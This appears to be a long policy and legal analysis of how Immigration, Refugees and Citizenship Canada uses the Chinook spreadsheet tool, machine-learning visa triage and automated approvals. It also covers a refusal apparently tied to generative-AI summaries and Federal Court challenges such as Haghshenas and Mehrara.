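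Researchers could test whether Chinook affects decisions by giving the same applications to two groups of officers, one with Chinook and one with GCMS alone, and comparing the outcomes. IRCC's 2020 study measured efficiency, and the department has not cited such a test in its briefings.

Some critics weaken their case by calling Chinook artificial intelligence. Zyfi's slides call it "definitely AI". A committee witness, whose evidence is on openparliament.ca, wanted IRCC to stop using Chinook until it understood the algorithms behind the AI and had shown that the tool was free of bias. Chinook is spreadsheet software with flags that officers submit, according to the sworn evidence, and IRCC has consistently said that it contains no AI or advanced analytics. The concerns about layout, flags and wording would be just as serious in an ordinary spreadsheet.

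### Whether the Directive covers Chinook

The Directive also covers systems that do not use AI, so IRCC's denial that Chinook uses AI does not exempt it. Chinook easily meets three of the five conditions for coverage: IRCC is a department, a visa refusal is an administrative decision, and officers use the tool on real applications. It is less clear whether Chinook meets the other two, which are that it assists an officer's judgment and that it is recent enough.

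IRCC usually says that Chinook neither makes nor recommends decisions. This was a stronger argument against applying the Directive to Chinook before the Directive's scope widened in 2023. According to the Government of Canada guide, the Directive now covers a system even if it only provides information to the officer who decides.

IRCC could still argue that Chinook is just a more convenient screen, and that it no more assists an officer's judgment in the sense the Directive intends than a larger monitor would. One of the guide's examples is a system that presents information from multiple sources, such as by matching data, whereas Chinook takes nearly everything from one source, GCMS.

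That argument works for the columns but not for the flags. Officers use their experience to decide which words and patterns deserve attention, and Chinook shows the results to colleagues who are deciding applications. The guide treats even simple software as covered when it relies on criteria that people developed using their own judgment. The suggested refusal wording also counts against IRCC, although the department could answer that it appears after the officer has decided. Chinook probably meets this condition.

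The better argument for IRCC is that Chinook's first version predates April 2020. The Directive therefore covers Chinook only if IRCC has significantly modified it since then.

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | IRCC deploys the first version |
| 2019 | IRCC officially launches the tool |
| April 2020 | The Directive's cut-off date |
| October 2021 | Some offices use a web or cloud version |
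| May 2022 | IRCC expects to finish moving Chinook to the cloud by the end of March 2023 |
| By 2023 | Officers use a version called Chinook 3+ |
| February 2024 | IRCC still describes the cloud version as in early development |
| November 2024 | BCF reports that IRCC is deploying a cloud version |
| April 2026 | IRCC's website describes a new cloud version as in testing |

IRCC says it has made multiple updates since 2018 and continues to develop the tool. It has not published a dated list of changes, so it is unclear whether any update after April 2020 was significant. A new way of matching risk indicators to applications would probably be significant because it could affect the decision, while a new column for postal codes would hardly count. The name Chinook 3+ suggests a substantial revision but does not show what changed.

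The move to the cloud may not be exempt. The guide exempts "as-is migration", and IRCC says that the new version performs the same functions with better privacy and security. But in 2021 IRCC had a contract worth roughly $1.8 million with the consulting firm Accenture to develop a product "to replace Chinook" on a different software platform. If that product or a similar one goes into use, it would be fair to treat it as a system that IRCC procured or developed after April 2020, even if officers see the same columns, because rebuilding a tool is different from moving it to another server.

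IRCC also says it is expanding its processing aids to more permanent and temporary residence applications. If Chinook is one of those aids, its expansion is easier to classify, because serving new clients or delivering another service counts as a significant modification.

Even if the Directive covered Chinook, the final-decision rule would not apply if the tool scored Level II, like most of IRCC's other systems. At Level III the rule would apply, but IRCC could point out that an officer already makes every decision. The practical gains for applicants would come from other safeguards. Even at Level II, IRCC would have to arrange a peer review and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The woman in Manila would then know about Chinook before she received a refusal, and an outside expert would have had a chance to ask why the tool does not track whether officers open the file.

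### The assessment IRCC promised

In its February 2024 briefing, IRCC said it was conducting an AIA and a Gender-based Analysis Plus for Chinook, following recommendations in two reports by the House of Commons immigration committee. It expected to complete both "in fall 2023", which had already passed.

No published AIA for Chinook has been found since. The Open Government Portal has later IRCC assessments for passports and study permit extensions, but none of the 24 assessments in the earlier table is for Chinook. IRCC may have finished the Chinook assessment without publishing it, or abandoned it.

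The promise was not an admission that the Directive applies, since departments may complete an AIA voluntarily and IRCC described the two assessments as additional oversight in its response to the committee. IRCC has broken no rule by leaving the assessment unpublished unless the Directive covers Chinook, in which case it should have published one before putting the modified version into use. IRCC told Parliament in 2023 that nobody had found it in breach of the Directive, but did not say whether anyone had examined Chinook.

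A published assessment would help in either case, because IRCC would have to answer questions about the tool's audit trail and its effects on different groups. Its answers would show whether it regards the flags as part of the decision. *Chinook and Canadian immigration*, an article from CILA, an association of immigration lawyers, calls for checks within such tools to prevent errors and enough time for officers to review applications in full. The AIA would address the checks better than the review time, since its questions do not cover how long officers spend on a file.

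### Chinook in 2026

As of April 2026, IRCC's website still described Chinook as a tool that officers use for temporary residence applications. Karas and Asadi suggested in July that Chinook is best understood as an automated decision support tool. That label is more precise than "AI", but it does not place Chinook outside the Directive.

IRCC (2025) plans to replace GCMS, the system that made Chinook necessary, with a new case management platform. This phase of work runs from 2024 to 2027, and the initial rollout includes visitor applications. If the new platform loads quickly and shows a whole application on one screen, officers will no longer need a separate spreadsheet to view applications. They may still want the flags and suggested refusal wording, which IRCC could build into the platform. If it did, it could not rely on Chinook's 2018 origins to keep those features outside the Directive.

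## Predictive triage and automated approvals in immigration

Other software has already sorted the Manila application by the time an officer opens it in Chinook. IRCC uses separate systems to rate an application's complexity, assign it to an officer and, in routine cases, approve part of it before any officer has looked at that part. People often confuse these systems with Chinook, but several of them use machine learning.

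The main example is the visitor visa system. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister, the department started in 2018 with models for online applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated both models and added a third for the rest of the world, which would sort the Manila file. IRCC has built similar systems for other temporary and permanent programs. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released in February 2026, reports that this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications.

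### How past decisions become rules

The visitor visa models learn from officers' past decisions. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* gives the example of a tool that scans many old applications to estimate how likely an officer is to approve a similar one, or what expertise it needs.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines IRCC's AIA for the visitor visa system and a technical review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. The system's model is a decision tree, which divides applications into groups using a series of questions. Suppose the first question is whether IRCC approved the applicant for a visit in the past ten years, and the second is whether she has a job. Each path through the tree ends in a group of past applicants with a known approval rate. If officers approved 990 of the 1,000 people in one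 group, IRCC could write an if-then rule that treats new applicants with the same answers as routine.

IRCC keeps the actual rules confidential, but its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) mentions that approval in the past ten years can make an application non-complex.

Refusals were a relatively small part of the data, which makes a decision tree harder to train. If officers had approved 850 of 1,000 applications, a model that approved everyone would be right 85% of the time but useless for sorting. The modellers dealt with this by leaving out some of the approvals, a method called under-sampling, so that the tree had to learn what distinguishes the refusals.

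The National Research Council suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the decision trees because it could explain them. The trees may be somewhat less accurate, but staff can read the path through the tree that put a file in its group.

IRCC staff review the rules before the system uses them and control any updates. The National Research Council endorsed retraining the models every three months. As long as staff decide when new rules take effect, this retraining is compatible with the government's statement to Parliament, on openparliament.ca, that the systems do not learn or adjust on their own.

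A tree trained this way predicts what an officer would have decided, not whether the visitor would have left Canada on time. Nobody can check whether refused applicants would have left on time, because they never came. If officers used to be too suspicious of young single applicants, the tree will classify fewer of them as routine. Retraining may not correct this, and it becomes harder once the software approves eligibility for a group, because officers mostly stop judging eligibility for that group. IRCC then has to send some of those files back to officers if it wants new human decisions to train on.

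### What the software can approve

Rules written by experienced officers first send complex cases directly to an officer. The model then sorts the rest into tiers of low, medium and high complexity, according to the Bellissimo Law Group.

For certain straightforward applications, the software approves eligibility, which means finding that the applicant meets the visa requirements, including that she will leave at the end of her stay. The software could therefore decide in the Manila applicant's favour a question on which an officer might have refused her. An officer would still check her admissibility, such as whether she has a criminal record, and make the final decision. The officer may also reopen the eligibility finding if something in the file warrants it.

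If the software does not approve her eligibility, an officer assesses both parts. The software cannot refuse her or recommend a refusal.

IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* shows that other programs divide the work differently.

| Program | Source of the rules | What the software can approve | What an officer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas from overseas | Officers and machine learning | Eligibility in routine cases | Checks admissibility, makes the final decision |
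| Spouses and partners | Officers and machine learning | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant in routine cases | Checks admissibility, makes the final decision |
| Privately sponsored refugees | Officers | The sponsor's part in routine cases | Assesses the refugee, makes the final decision |
| International Experience Canada work permits | Officers | Eligibility in routine cases | Checks admissibility, makes the final decision |
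| Emergency travel from Ukraine | Officers | Some applications in full | Decides the rest |
| Electronic travel authorization (eTA) | Officers | Some applications in full | Decides the rest |

Many travellers who do not need a visa must get an Electronic Travel Authorization (eTA) before flying to Canada. Software grants some eTAs with no officer involved. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada treats an Algorithmic Impact Assessment as unnecessary for this system because it developed the system before these assessments were compulsory.

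The Ukraine measure better illustrates the final-decision rule because it does have an AIA. Its Level II rating allowed IRCC to automate some final approvals, which it could not have done at Level III.

IRCC's assurances about human decisions differ in scope. When IRCC (2022) announced the expansion of visitor visa triage, it promised that officers would continue to make the final decision on all visitor visa applications. The 2026 briefing covers the whole department, but it assigns officers only the final decisions "to refuse applications".

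The work permit model for International Experience Canada, a program for young people from abroad, also differs from the visitor visa system in where its rules come from. According to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, the model uses criteria that officers already applied, and IRCC did not use advanced analytics or AI to produce them. An officer could therefore explain the reason for each rule. If a rule came from a decision tree, an officer could state the rule, but the only reason for it may be that past applicants with those answers usually succeeded.

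IRCC also has tools that only assign files, including one for study permits and one for visitor visa applications made inside Canada. They use officers' rules about "file properties", and IRCC considers an AIA unnecessary because the tools do not make or recommend decisions. This is a narrow reading of the Directive, which also covers related assessments. A rule that sends certain applicants to a fraud specialist would probably count as a related assessment, but IRCC does not list the properties, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses such rules.

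### Why IRCC automates approvals but not refusals

The two kinds of mistake have different consequences. If the software wrongly finds the Manila applicant eligible, she gets her visa and Canada may have a visitor who overstays. If it wrongly refused her, she would miss the wedding and might have to disclose the refusal in later applications. An officer who sees the file after an automated approval may also catch a mistaken finding of eligibility.

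Refusals are also harder to automate lawfully, because a decision tree based on travel history and employment cannot generate reasons that address a letter from the applicant's employer. An approval rarely needs such reasons, because the applicant has nothing to challenge.

IRCC's argument for automated approvals is mostly that they save time. For example, if an office receives 1,000 applications a month and an officer needs ten minutes to assess eligibility for each, software that approves eligibility for 400 of them saves about 67 hours. Officers could spend nearly seven extra minutes on each of the other 600, or decide them sooner.

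Whether the 600 gain anything depends on how managers use the saved hours. IRCC says it wants all applicants to benefit from automating spousal applications, including those whom the software does not approve. But if the department has fewer officers or receives more applications, officers may need all the saved time just to keep up with the work.

### Whether the remaining applicants lose out

If a ten-year rule applies, the software would approve the eligibility of a woman in Manila who visited Canada nine years ago, while a woman there with the same job, savings and family who visited eleven years ago would have to satisfy an officer.

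Officers sometimes refuse strong applications. If they refuse one in 20, the second woman faces a 5% risk that the first mostly avoids. The software put her at this disadvantage because it determined which of them would have to convince an officer that she would go home. She is still no worse off than she would have been before 2018, and a person decides her case.

This matters more if the disadvantage falls on particular groups. If officers usually refuse applicants from a country, people from that country are less likely to have an earlier approval. A rule that rewards earlier approvals can then pass on the effects of old refusals, even if it never mentions nationality. The Canadian Bar Association similarly worries that AI could hide exclusion in an area of law with a long history of it.

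Waiting can also harm applicants, since a visa that arrives after the wedding is no more use to them than a refusal. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, grouped them by topic with software and read the relevant ones. About 5% of the posts were specifically about visitor visas. Applicants compared waiting times and tried to work out how much money they needed in the bank. IRCC had refused one person's application for their parents and brother to visit over the summer. The person, now pregnant, had applied again for the parents and worried about another refusal before a November due date.

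IRCC, by contrast, rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that it only sorts applications and makes favourable findings. The Reddit posts are good evidence that delays and refusals can harm applicants, but poor evidence that triage causes these outcomes, because people with bad experiences are more likely to post and none of them can see how the software sorted their file.

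Refusal rates for each tier would not show whether the sorting affects officers' decisions either, because the model is supposed to put harder cases in the higher tiers, where officers should refuse more people anyway. IRCC could learn more by sending a random sample of files that qualify for automated approval through ordinary review, without telling the officers. If officers refused 4% of the sample on eligibility, that would be a fair estimate of the share of other applicants in the group who avoid refusal because of the software. IRCC could then check whether some nationalities rarely qualify for automated approval despite having similar finances and travel histories.

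New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that no independent review has examined whether the triage system produces uneven outcomes. There is some reason to conduct one, because a parliamentary committee investigated in 2022 why the study permit approval rate for French-speaking African applicants had fallen as low as 27%, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. By 2023 the rate was 34%, against 38% for English-speaking African applicants. These figures are not evidence of bias in the visitor visa model, since they concern study permits, which IRCC assigns using officers' rules alone. But a model trained on officers' visitor visa decisions could reproduce a similar bias if those decisions contained one.

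Applicants who suspect that triage hurt them can do little about it. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that there is no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a role. Applicants can challenge a refusal in court, but if their only complaint is that someone else got an easier route, the reasons for the refusal will not mention it.

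In *Drawing the Line*, Bellissimo (2026) objects to IRCC's use of the officer's final decision to justify this secrecy. The department treats its systems as internal tools because a person decides, and sees less need for disclosure or consultation as a result. The case of the two women in Manila shows why this is unsatisfactory, because the rule that separated them operated before either officer was involved.

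### What officers know about the sorting

The AIA for visitor visas states that officers are unaware of the triage rules and receive no information about the system's analysis, so they presumably don't see the tier either. This is meant to keep the software from influencing officers, since one who saw "high complexity" beside a name might start looking for a reason to refuse.

The separation cannot be complete, because an officer can presumably see whether a file's eligibility has already been approved and infer that the software did not find the other files routine. IRCC evidently recognizes the problem, because it trains officers that the lack of an automated approval does not mean they should refuse. The training is sensible, but IRCC has not published any test of whether it works. An officer who spends all day on the harder files may also come to expect problems in them, whatever label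 she sees.

Withholding the tier from officers also has drawbacks. An officer who does not know how the software classified an applicant cannot report a misclassification or tell a refused applicant how the system's output affected the case. The November 2024 draft of the Directive would have required the department to explain that effect at Level III, so someone else at IRCC would have to keep a record of it and add it to the explanation.

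Risk indicators, some of which can come from the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, are separate from complexity tiers. IRCC says it does not share the tool's output directly with the officers who decide applications, and that there are two human steps between the output and a decision. Moayyed, the applicants' lawyer in *Mehrara*, argues that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse once a file has a high-risk flag. In thousands of cases, however, she has seen such flags mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times. The notes don't show whether flags are rare or officers seldom record them.

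Moayyed also cites internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes reviewing each temporary residence application. If the figures include files with automated approvals, officers may spend much longer on some files than on others. For example, the average would be 1.9 minutes if they spent 30 seconds on each of 60% of files and four minutes on each of the rest. Even four minutes is not long to read bank statements, an employer's letter and an explanation of family ties.

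Another lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, gave weaker evidence of shallow review when he told Daily Hive about a refusal whose reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. Officers who use Chinook send the decision and the reasons to the main system together, so the times may match because of the upload rather than because nobody considered the file.

### Quality checks and peer reviews

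IRCC's AIA for the visitor visa system lists bias testing, a Gender-based Analysis Plus, audit trails and a log of overrides, as well as consultations with academics, immigration lawyers and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. An IRCC official told a parliamentary committee that subject matter experts check the rules against the law and that the department reviews them for discriminatory effects (openparliament.ca).

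Most of this describes procedure. The AIA repeatedly notes that the underlying documents are not public, so outsiders cannot see how many files IRCC tested, which groups it compared or what differences it found. The override log would be especially useful, although a low override rate alone could reflect either accurate rules or cursory checking.

In its review, which is public, the National Research Council called the method "excellent, simple and clear" and judged that IRCC's documentation and choice of software kept the risk of irreproducible results low. It recommended that IRCC monitor the settings used in retraining. The reviewers concentrated on the model and gave little attention to how officers decide the files it sends them.

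The review dates from 2018, before the Directive existed, and according to the Government of Canada record, it does not cover everything the Directive requires reviewers to consider. It also could not have covered the versions that IRCC introduced in January 2022, including the model that would sort the Manila application. The Directive requires a peer review at Level II, and a 2018 review of the general method is a weak basis for meeting that requirement.

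IRCC has disclosed more about its work permit model for International Experience Canada, which is simpler, than about its visitor visa system. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed the work permit model, and IRCC published the peer review and a Gender-based Analysis Plus along with the AIA. The visitor visa system would benefit more from the same review and disclosure, because its rules come partly from patterns that no officer chose.

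### Generative AI and the Adé refusal

Generative AI can write false statements about an applicant. A decision tree doesn't pose this risk, although it can put a file in the wrong group. IRCC's policy on generative AI has a gap.

In November 2024 the government told Parliament that IRCC did not use external generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to support decisions on applications. The February 2026 briefing says IRCC does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". But it also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's current uses, and describes a new internal chatbot, IRCC Assistant (Beta), that helps employees write, summarize and analyze. The AI strategy classes summaries as everyday administrative work outside the decision-making process, and says staff will rigorously check AI-generated information against reliable sources.

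A summary can be administrative work and still support a decision, as when an officer reads a summary of someone's job duties before deciding whether those duties qualify.

Later in February 2026, IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University. The refusal letter said her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. It listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. She had never done this work or claimed to have done it.

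The Toronto Star first reported the refusal in March. Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026) describes the Star's report in detail, although its headline gets the applicant's nationality wrong. Later accounts, including the lawyer Powell's column *When AI gets it wrong* (2026) and a MobileSyrup article, cover the same refusal, so they don't add further cases.

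The letter carried a disclaimer about generative AI, believed to be the first in an IRCC refusal. In it, IRCC said that an officer had verified all generated content and that generative AI "was not used to make or recommend a decision," according to the Star, as quoted in haroldbasset's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. IRCC later repeated that a human officer made the decision. Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file.

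Generative AI supported the processing of the application and an officer refused it, but what the software produced has not been established. Vukelic believes that the software invented the job description, and MobileSyrup states this as fact, but IRCC has not released the generated text or named the tool. According to Moving2Canada, IRCC had referred to a completely different occupation code from the one Adé used. The false duties could therefore have come from material about the wrong occupation, or even from another person's file, whether or not the software was involved.

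In any of these versions, the officer clearly erred by signing a letter that described a biomedical researcher as someone who wires control panels. Either the software wrote the description and the verification failed, or a person wrote it and nobody compared it with the application. The final-decision rule would not have helped Adé, because a human had already made the final decision. The 2024 draft's requirement to review a system's output for accuracy would have addressed this failure more directly if the system had been at Level III and the officer had followed the requirement.

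If the tool summarized Adé's duties for the officer, the Directive probably covers it and required IRCC to complete an AIA before using it on real files. None of the titles of the 11 IRCC assessments listed earlier refers to generative AI.

The case came up in the Senate in April, when a senator asked how the government would keep AI errors from harming qualified applicants. In the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026), the government's representative, Pierre Moreau, replied that AI sorts files and makes no final decisions. Asked whether faulty sorting could keep a human from reviewing a file, Moreau said that "they are not triaging people", although IRCC itself uses the word "triage" for its visa system. The exchange also conflated two technologies. The sorting models do not generate text, so the concern about invented facts applies to whatever tool IRCC used on Adé's application.

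A second error came to light in November. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that a Federal Court judge found that a citation to a nonexistent source undermined a decision to remove the refugee status of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. Generative AI is known for inventing such citations, but people also make citation errors, so the citation alone does not prove that the adjudicator used AI.

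## Haghshenas and later Federal Court challenges

Between March 2023 and November 2025, applicants in at least eight Federal Court cases argued that a refusal was unfair or unreasonable because an officer had used Chinook. The judges rejected the argument every time. One applicant, Fatemah Mehrara, won on another ground, because the officer did not address her evidence in the reasons. *Haghshenas* came first, and later judges largely followed it.

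### A work permit for an elevator business

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, wanted to run a business installing and servicing elevators and escalators in British Columbia. In October 2021 he applied for a work permit for entrepreneurs, which required him to show that the business would bring Canada a significant benefit. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused the permit in March 2022.

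The Federal Court (2023) reproduced the officer's notes in its judgment. The business plan predicted a first-year profit of more than $540,000 without evidence of a single client. It set the engineer's salary below the provincial average and budgeted for an office but not a warehouse. Haghshenas had also not shown that the company had completed its registration as a licensed contractor. The officer saw no significant benefit to Canada and was not satisfied that Haghshenas would leave at the end of his stay.

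These notes made it hard to argue that software had decided the case. Chinook can suggest standard wording about finances or family ties, but the notes mentioned the missing warehouse, apparently because someone had read the plan closely.

Haghshenas's lawyer made two arguments about Chinook. The first was that the process was unfair because artificial intelligence "generated by Microsoft" had produced the decision. The second was that no decision made with Chinook could be reasonable until everyone concerned had an explanation of how machine learning had replaced human input. The lawyer also alleged bias, complained about the five-month wait, and said the officer had overlooked reasons for Haghshenas to return to Iran, such as the wife and children who would stay there.

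Justice Henry Brown heard the case on 28 March 2023 and dismissed it three days later. He found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. His task was to decide whether that decision was reasonable and fair, and he considered the use of AI irrelevant to that question. He wrote that setting aside a reasonable decision because of the tool used in making it would "elevate process over substance."

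That phrase fits poorly as an answer to a complaint about fairness, because fairness concerns process, and a court can set aside a sensible decision if the procedure was unfair. Justice Brown acknowledged elsewhere in the judgment that review also covers fairness, so he probably did not mean the phrase as broadly as it reads. Justice Mandy Aylen was more careful three months later in *Ardestani*. She wrote that whether there was a breach depends on the facts of the case, including the procedure the officer followed and the reasons.

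Justice Brown also accepted that AI had assembled some of the officer's input. IRCC denies that Chinook uses AI, and if the later evidence about Chinook is right, the assistance came from a spreadsheet. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, points out that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works and that the government's pleadings did not rebut the applicant's description. The judge therefore relied on an assumption that neither side had tested. Fasken's *Aye-Aye to AI* (2023), a law firm bulletin, calls *Haghshenas* the first reported Canadian decision on AI assistance in administrative decisions.

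Fasken also notes that courts may still have to decide how much human input a decision needs to count as human. Justice Brown did not have to decide this, because nothing suggested that the officer had merely confirmed somebody else's result. The final-decision rule raises the same question, but the judgment does not mention the Directive or record any argument that relies on it.

### Proof that Chinook affected the outcome

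The cases that followed turned mostly on evidence.

| Case | Decided | Application | Evidence about Chinook | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Haghshenas* | March 2023 | Work permit, elevator business | None on how it works | Dismissed |
| *Raja* | May 2023 | Work permit, restaurant | None linking it to the refusal | Dismissed |
| *Ardestani* | June 2023 | Work permit, livestock consulting | General criticism only | Dismissed |
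| *Jamali* | October 2023 | Work permit, IT consulting | None | Dismissed |
| *Mehrara* | October 2024 | Study permit, and a visa for her son | Long affidavit, officer's testimony | Set aside for poor reasons |
| *Juarez Lopez* | November 2025 | Study permit | Matching time stamps | Dismissed |

Afzal Raja had owned a Pakistani restaurant in Abadan, Iran, for about 30 years and wanted to open another in Georgina, Ontario. He argued that Chinook let officers write notes on many files in a fraction of the usual time, so nobody could have assessed his application properly. Justice Shirzad Ahmed of the Federal Court replied in 2023 that Raja was free to show how the tool had made his own case unfair, but had offered no evidence that it had.

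In the refusal, the officer wrote that Raja was not listed among his company's directors, but the articles of incorporation listed him. Justice Ahmed treated this mistake as minor because the documents still did not show how much of the company Raja owned and the officer had other reasons for refusing. An officer working from a summary could easily make such a mistake, but so could one reading the articles in a hurry, and Raja had no way to find out which had happened.

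In *Ardestani*, the same lawyer who had acted for Haghshenas and Raja asked the government's lawyer to answer five questions at the hearing. Justice Aylen refused because a judicial review is not an examination for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side questions the other. The Federal Court (2023) had already rejected many of the lawyer's arguments twice, and Justice Aylen called raising them again, together with the questions, an abuse of process. She also found that "baseless musings" about Chinook's development and operation could not show that a decision was unreasonable.

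Saeed Jamali asked the court to presume that "not enough human input" had gone into his file. Justice Andrew Little of the Federal Court (2023) called this speculative because Jamali had filed no evidence of what the software does. The record showed a fair amount of human input. An officer in Edmonton made notes on the application and sent it to Ankara for closer review of the business plan, the finances and Jamali's language ability, and an officer there wrote the refusal.

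These four rulings, and two more from 2023 that Justice Little cited, *Zargar* and *Shirkavand*, involved the same work permit program and much the same arguments, so they are less independent than six separate rulings might seem. Together they establish that an applicant needs evidence, but they give little indication of how a court would treat good evidence.

Mehrara, who wanted to take a master's degree in management at Royal Roads University, presented much more evidence. Her lawyer filed a 1,105-page affidavit from William Tao, the immigration lawyer who has studied Chinook, and cross-examined the officer. Justice Michael Battista of the Federal Court (2024) admitted the affidavit for its background on the technology but gave no weight to its legal arguments.

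Mehrara alleged that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, meaning it had kept her from exercising independent judgment. The evidence was indirect. The officer had not produced the user manuals, her affidavit resembled another officer's, and Mehrara's side had estimated that she had little time for the file. Justice Battista found the claim speculative. Government lawyers might have drafted both affidavits, for instance, and the missing manuals did not show that the officer was unable to decide for herself.

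Ana Karen Juarez Lopez of Mexico applied to study personal fitness training in Calgary. In her file, the officer's reasons and the statement that Chinook had been used had the same time stamp. Her lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, had also told the press about a matching time stamp. Justice Sébastien Grammond of the Federal Court (2025) answered that the stamp does not show how long the officer spent on the application.

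Justice Grammond wrote that the use of Chinook does not, "without more", make a decision unreasonable or unfair. He indicated that an applicant could instead try to show that the officer ignored evidence, that information from Chinook unduly influenced the officer, or that the officer "did not really make the decision". The last argument is close to the final-decision rule, but it arises from ordinary administrative law, so it would not depend on a system's impact level.

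The Federal Court of Appeal could settle these questions for the judges below it. But in immigration cases, an applicant can appeal only if the judge certifies a serious question of general importance, and no judge did so in *Haghshenas*, *Raja*, *Ardestani*, *Mehrara* or *Juarez Lopez*. After the early rulings, Prehar expected that a judge would eventually certify the question of whether IRCC's use of AI or advanced analytics makes a decision unfair.

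### Access to Chinook's records

IRCC had wanted a ruling on Chinook before *Haghshenas*. In *Ocran*, the study permit case that produced much of the sworn evidence about the tool, the government asked the court to decide whether its record was deficient without the deleted spreadsheets. Justice Little declined in February 2022 because Abigail Ocran had not complained about the record, so there was no dispute to resolve. He dismissed her case on other grounds. In *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, Christian (2022) describes *Ocran* as the department's test case for judicial approval of Chinook, but says the approval "never came".

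More than a year passed before the next ruling. Prehar attributes the gap partly to settlements, and believes the government picked *Haghshenas* as its second test case. In a settlement, the government typically agrees to decide the application again, which helps the applicant but produces no judgment. Nobody outside the government can say how many cases it settled or why, but if it settled those with the most awkward facts and fought the others, the published rulings would make challenges to Chinook look weaker than they were.

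Justice Battista considered the records question in *Mehrara*. The visa office has to send the court all relevant documents it holds. Mehrara wanted the officer's working notes, the risk indicators and the Chinook spreadsheet, but had not made the usual motion for missing documents because IRCC had already deleted the material. The judge said a motion was still the proper procedure, but dealt with the issue as if Mehrara had made one.

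He decided that none of the material was relevant, because relevance depends on what the applicant has asked the court to review. Mehrara essentially complained that the reasons did not match her evidence, and the court could judge that from the reasons and the evidence alone. He treated the working notes as passing thoughts, not as reasons for the decision.

This test is hard on applicants. Before July 2025, the woman in Manila would generally have had to ask for the notes showing that the officer had used Chinook, so she might well have drafted her challenge without knowing that Chinook was involved. Mehrara's first filing alleged that she had received no reasons, which suggests that she had not seen the notes either. Applicants who now receive the notes with their refusal can at least raise Chinook in their challenge from the start.

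Justice Battista limited his ruling in ways that could help a later applicant. He described Chinook only "in its current iteration", in which it neither adds outside information nor recharacterizes the evidence, so the ruling would not cover a version that generated its own summaries. He also expected that files with risk indicators, which Mehrara's lacked, might need a fuller record. He wrote that if relevant material is missing, the judge should consider its absence when deciding whether the refusal was justified and transparent. An officer who refused a flagged application after IRCC had deleted the flag could therefore have trouble defending the refusal.

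*Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post last updated in July 2025 on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, reads *Mehrara* more pessimistically. It takes the case to mean that the government need not disclose anything further unless the reasons themselves show that the officer used a tool in a way that puts the decision in doubt. Its author knew of no Canadian case that met this condition.

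### Standard wording and the applicants who won

Applicants have had more success challenging the reasons given for refusals. Justice Grammond ruled for the applicant in two study permit cases from 2023, *Khosravi* and *Safarian*. The refusal in *Safarian* gave illogical stock reasons. Justice Grammond wrote in that case, as quoted by Prehar, that boilerplate "is not in itself objectionable", but the court must be satisfied that the officer considered the facts of the case.

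The applicant in *Khosravi* had explained her planned change of career in some detail, and the officer responded with a stock sentence. Justice Grammond concluded that the officer "simply did not consider the facts." He did not know whether the Chinook tool had caused this, but he warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if such a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application."

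Prehar calls *Safarian* the first win for an applicant challenging Chinook. More exactly, it was a win against illogical reasons, since the same sentences would have been just as illogical if the officer had typed them. The applicant therefore does not have to prove where the wording came from. Karas and Asadi draw a similar lesson from the case law, which is that an applicant who objects to the technology has to connect it to a concrete error, such as a failure to consider important evidence.

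In Mehrara's case, for example, the officer thought her ties to Iran were weak because her son would travel with her, but did not explain why her husband's staying behind counted for so little. The officer also saw no "logical progression" in her studies, although her study plan had set one out: she had a background in chemical engineering, had run a production business until the pandemic stopped it, and wanted management training to start again. Justice Battista found both conclusions unjustified and sent the applications to a different officer.

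The officer in *Juarez Lopez* used almost the same phrase, doubting that fitness training was "a reasonable progression of studies," but this time the court upheld the refusal. Juarez Lopez had written two paragraphs about her growing passion for fitness and a plan to open a gym with her father, and the record contained no business plan. Justice Grammond distinguished her case from *Khosravi* because her explanation was so vague. A stock phrase can therefore be enough to refuse a vague application, but not a detailed one.

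A later case in this line is *Bista* (2026), in which a Nepalese woman with a husband and two children at home had applied to study in Montreal. Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court remits case, as reasons of immigration minister's counsel can't replace*, reports that the minister's lawyer tried to fill obvious gaps in the officer's reasoning. The court did not accept this and sent the case back. The ruling means that the government cannot justify a generic refusal in standard wording by explaining it better in court.

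Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court overturns study permit denial due to inadequate consideration of family* describes another successful challenge. The applicant had stressed that she would return home to support her ageing parents, but the officer cited a lack of family ties without addressing this. The court found that the refusal's template language did not show that the officer had engaged with the application.

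The November 2026 ruling about a citation to a nonexistent source followed the same pattern. The error was visible in the text, so the judge could act on it without establishing whether AI had produced it.

### Evidence that only the department holds

The law presumes that an officer considered everything in the file unless the applicant shows otherwise. Critics object that an applicant, who did not see the decision being made, must prove how a tool affected it using records that the department either never made or deleted the same day.

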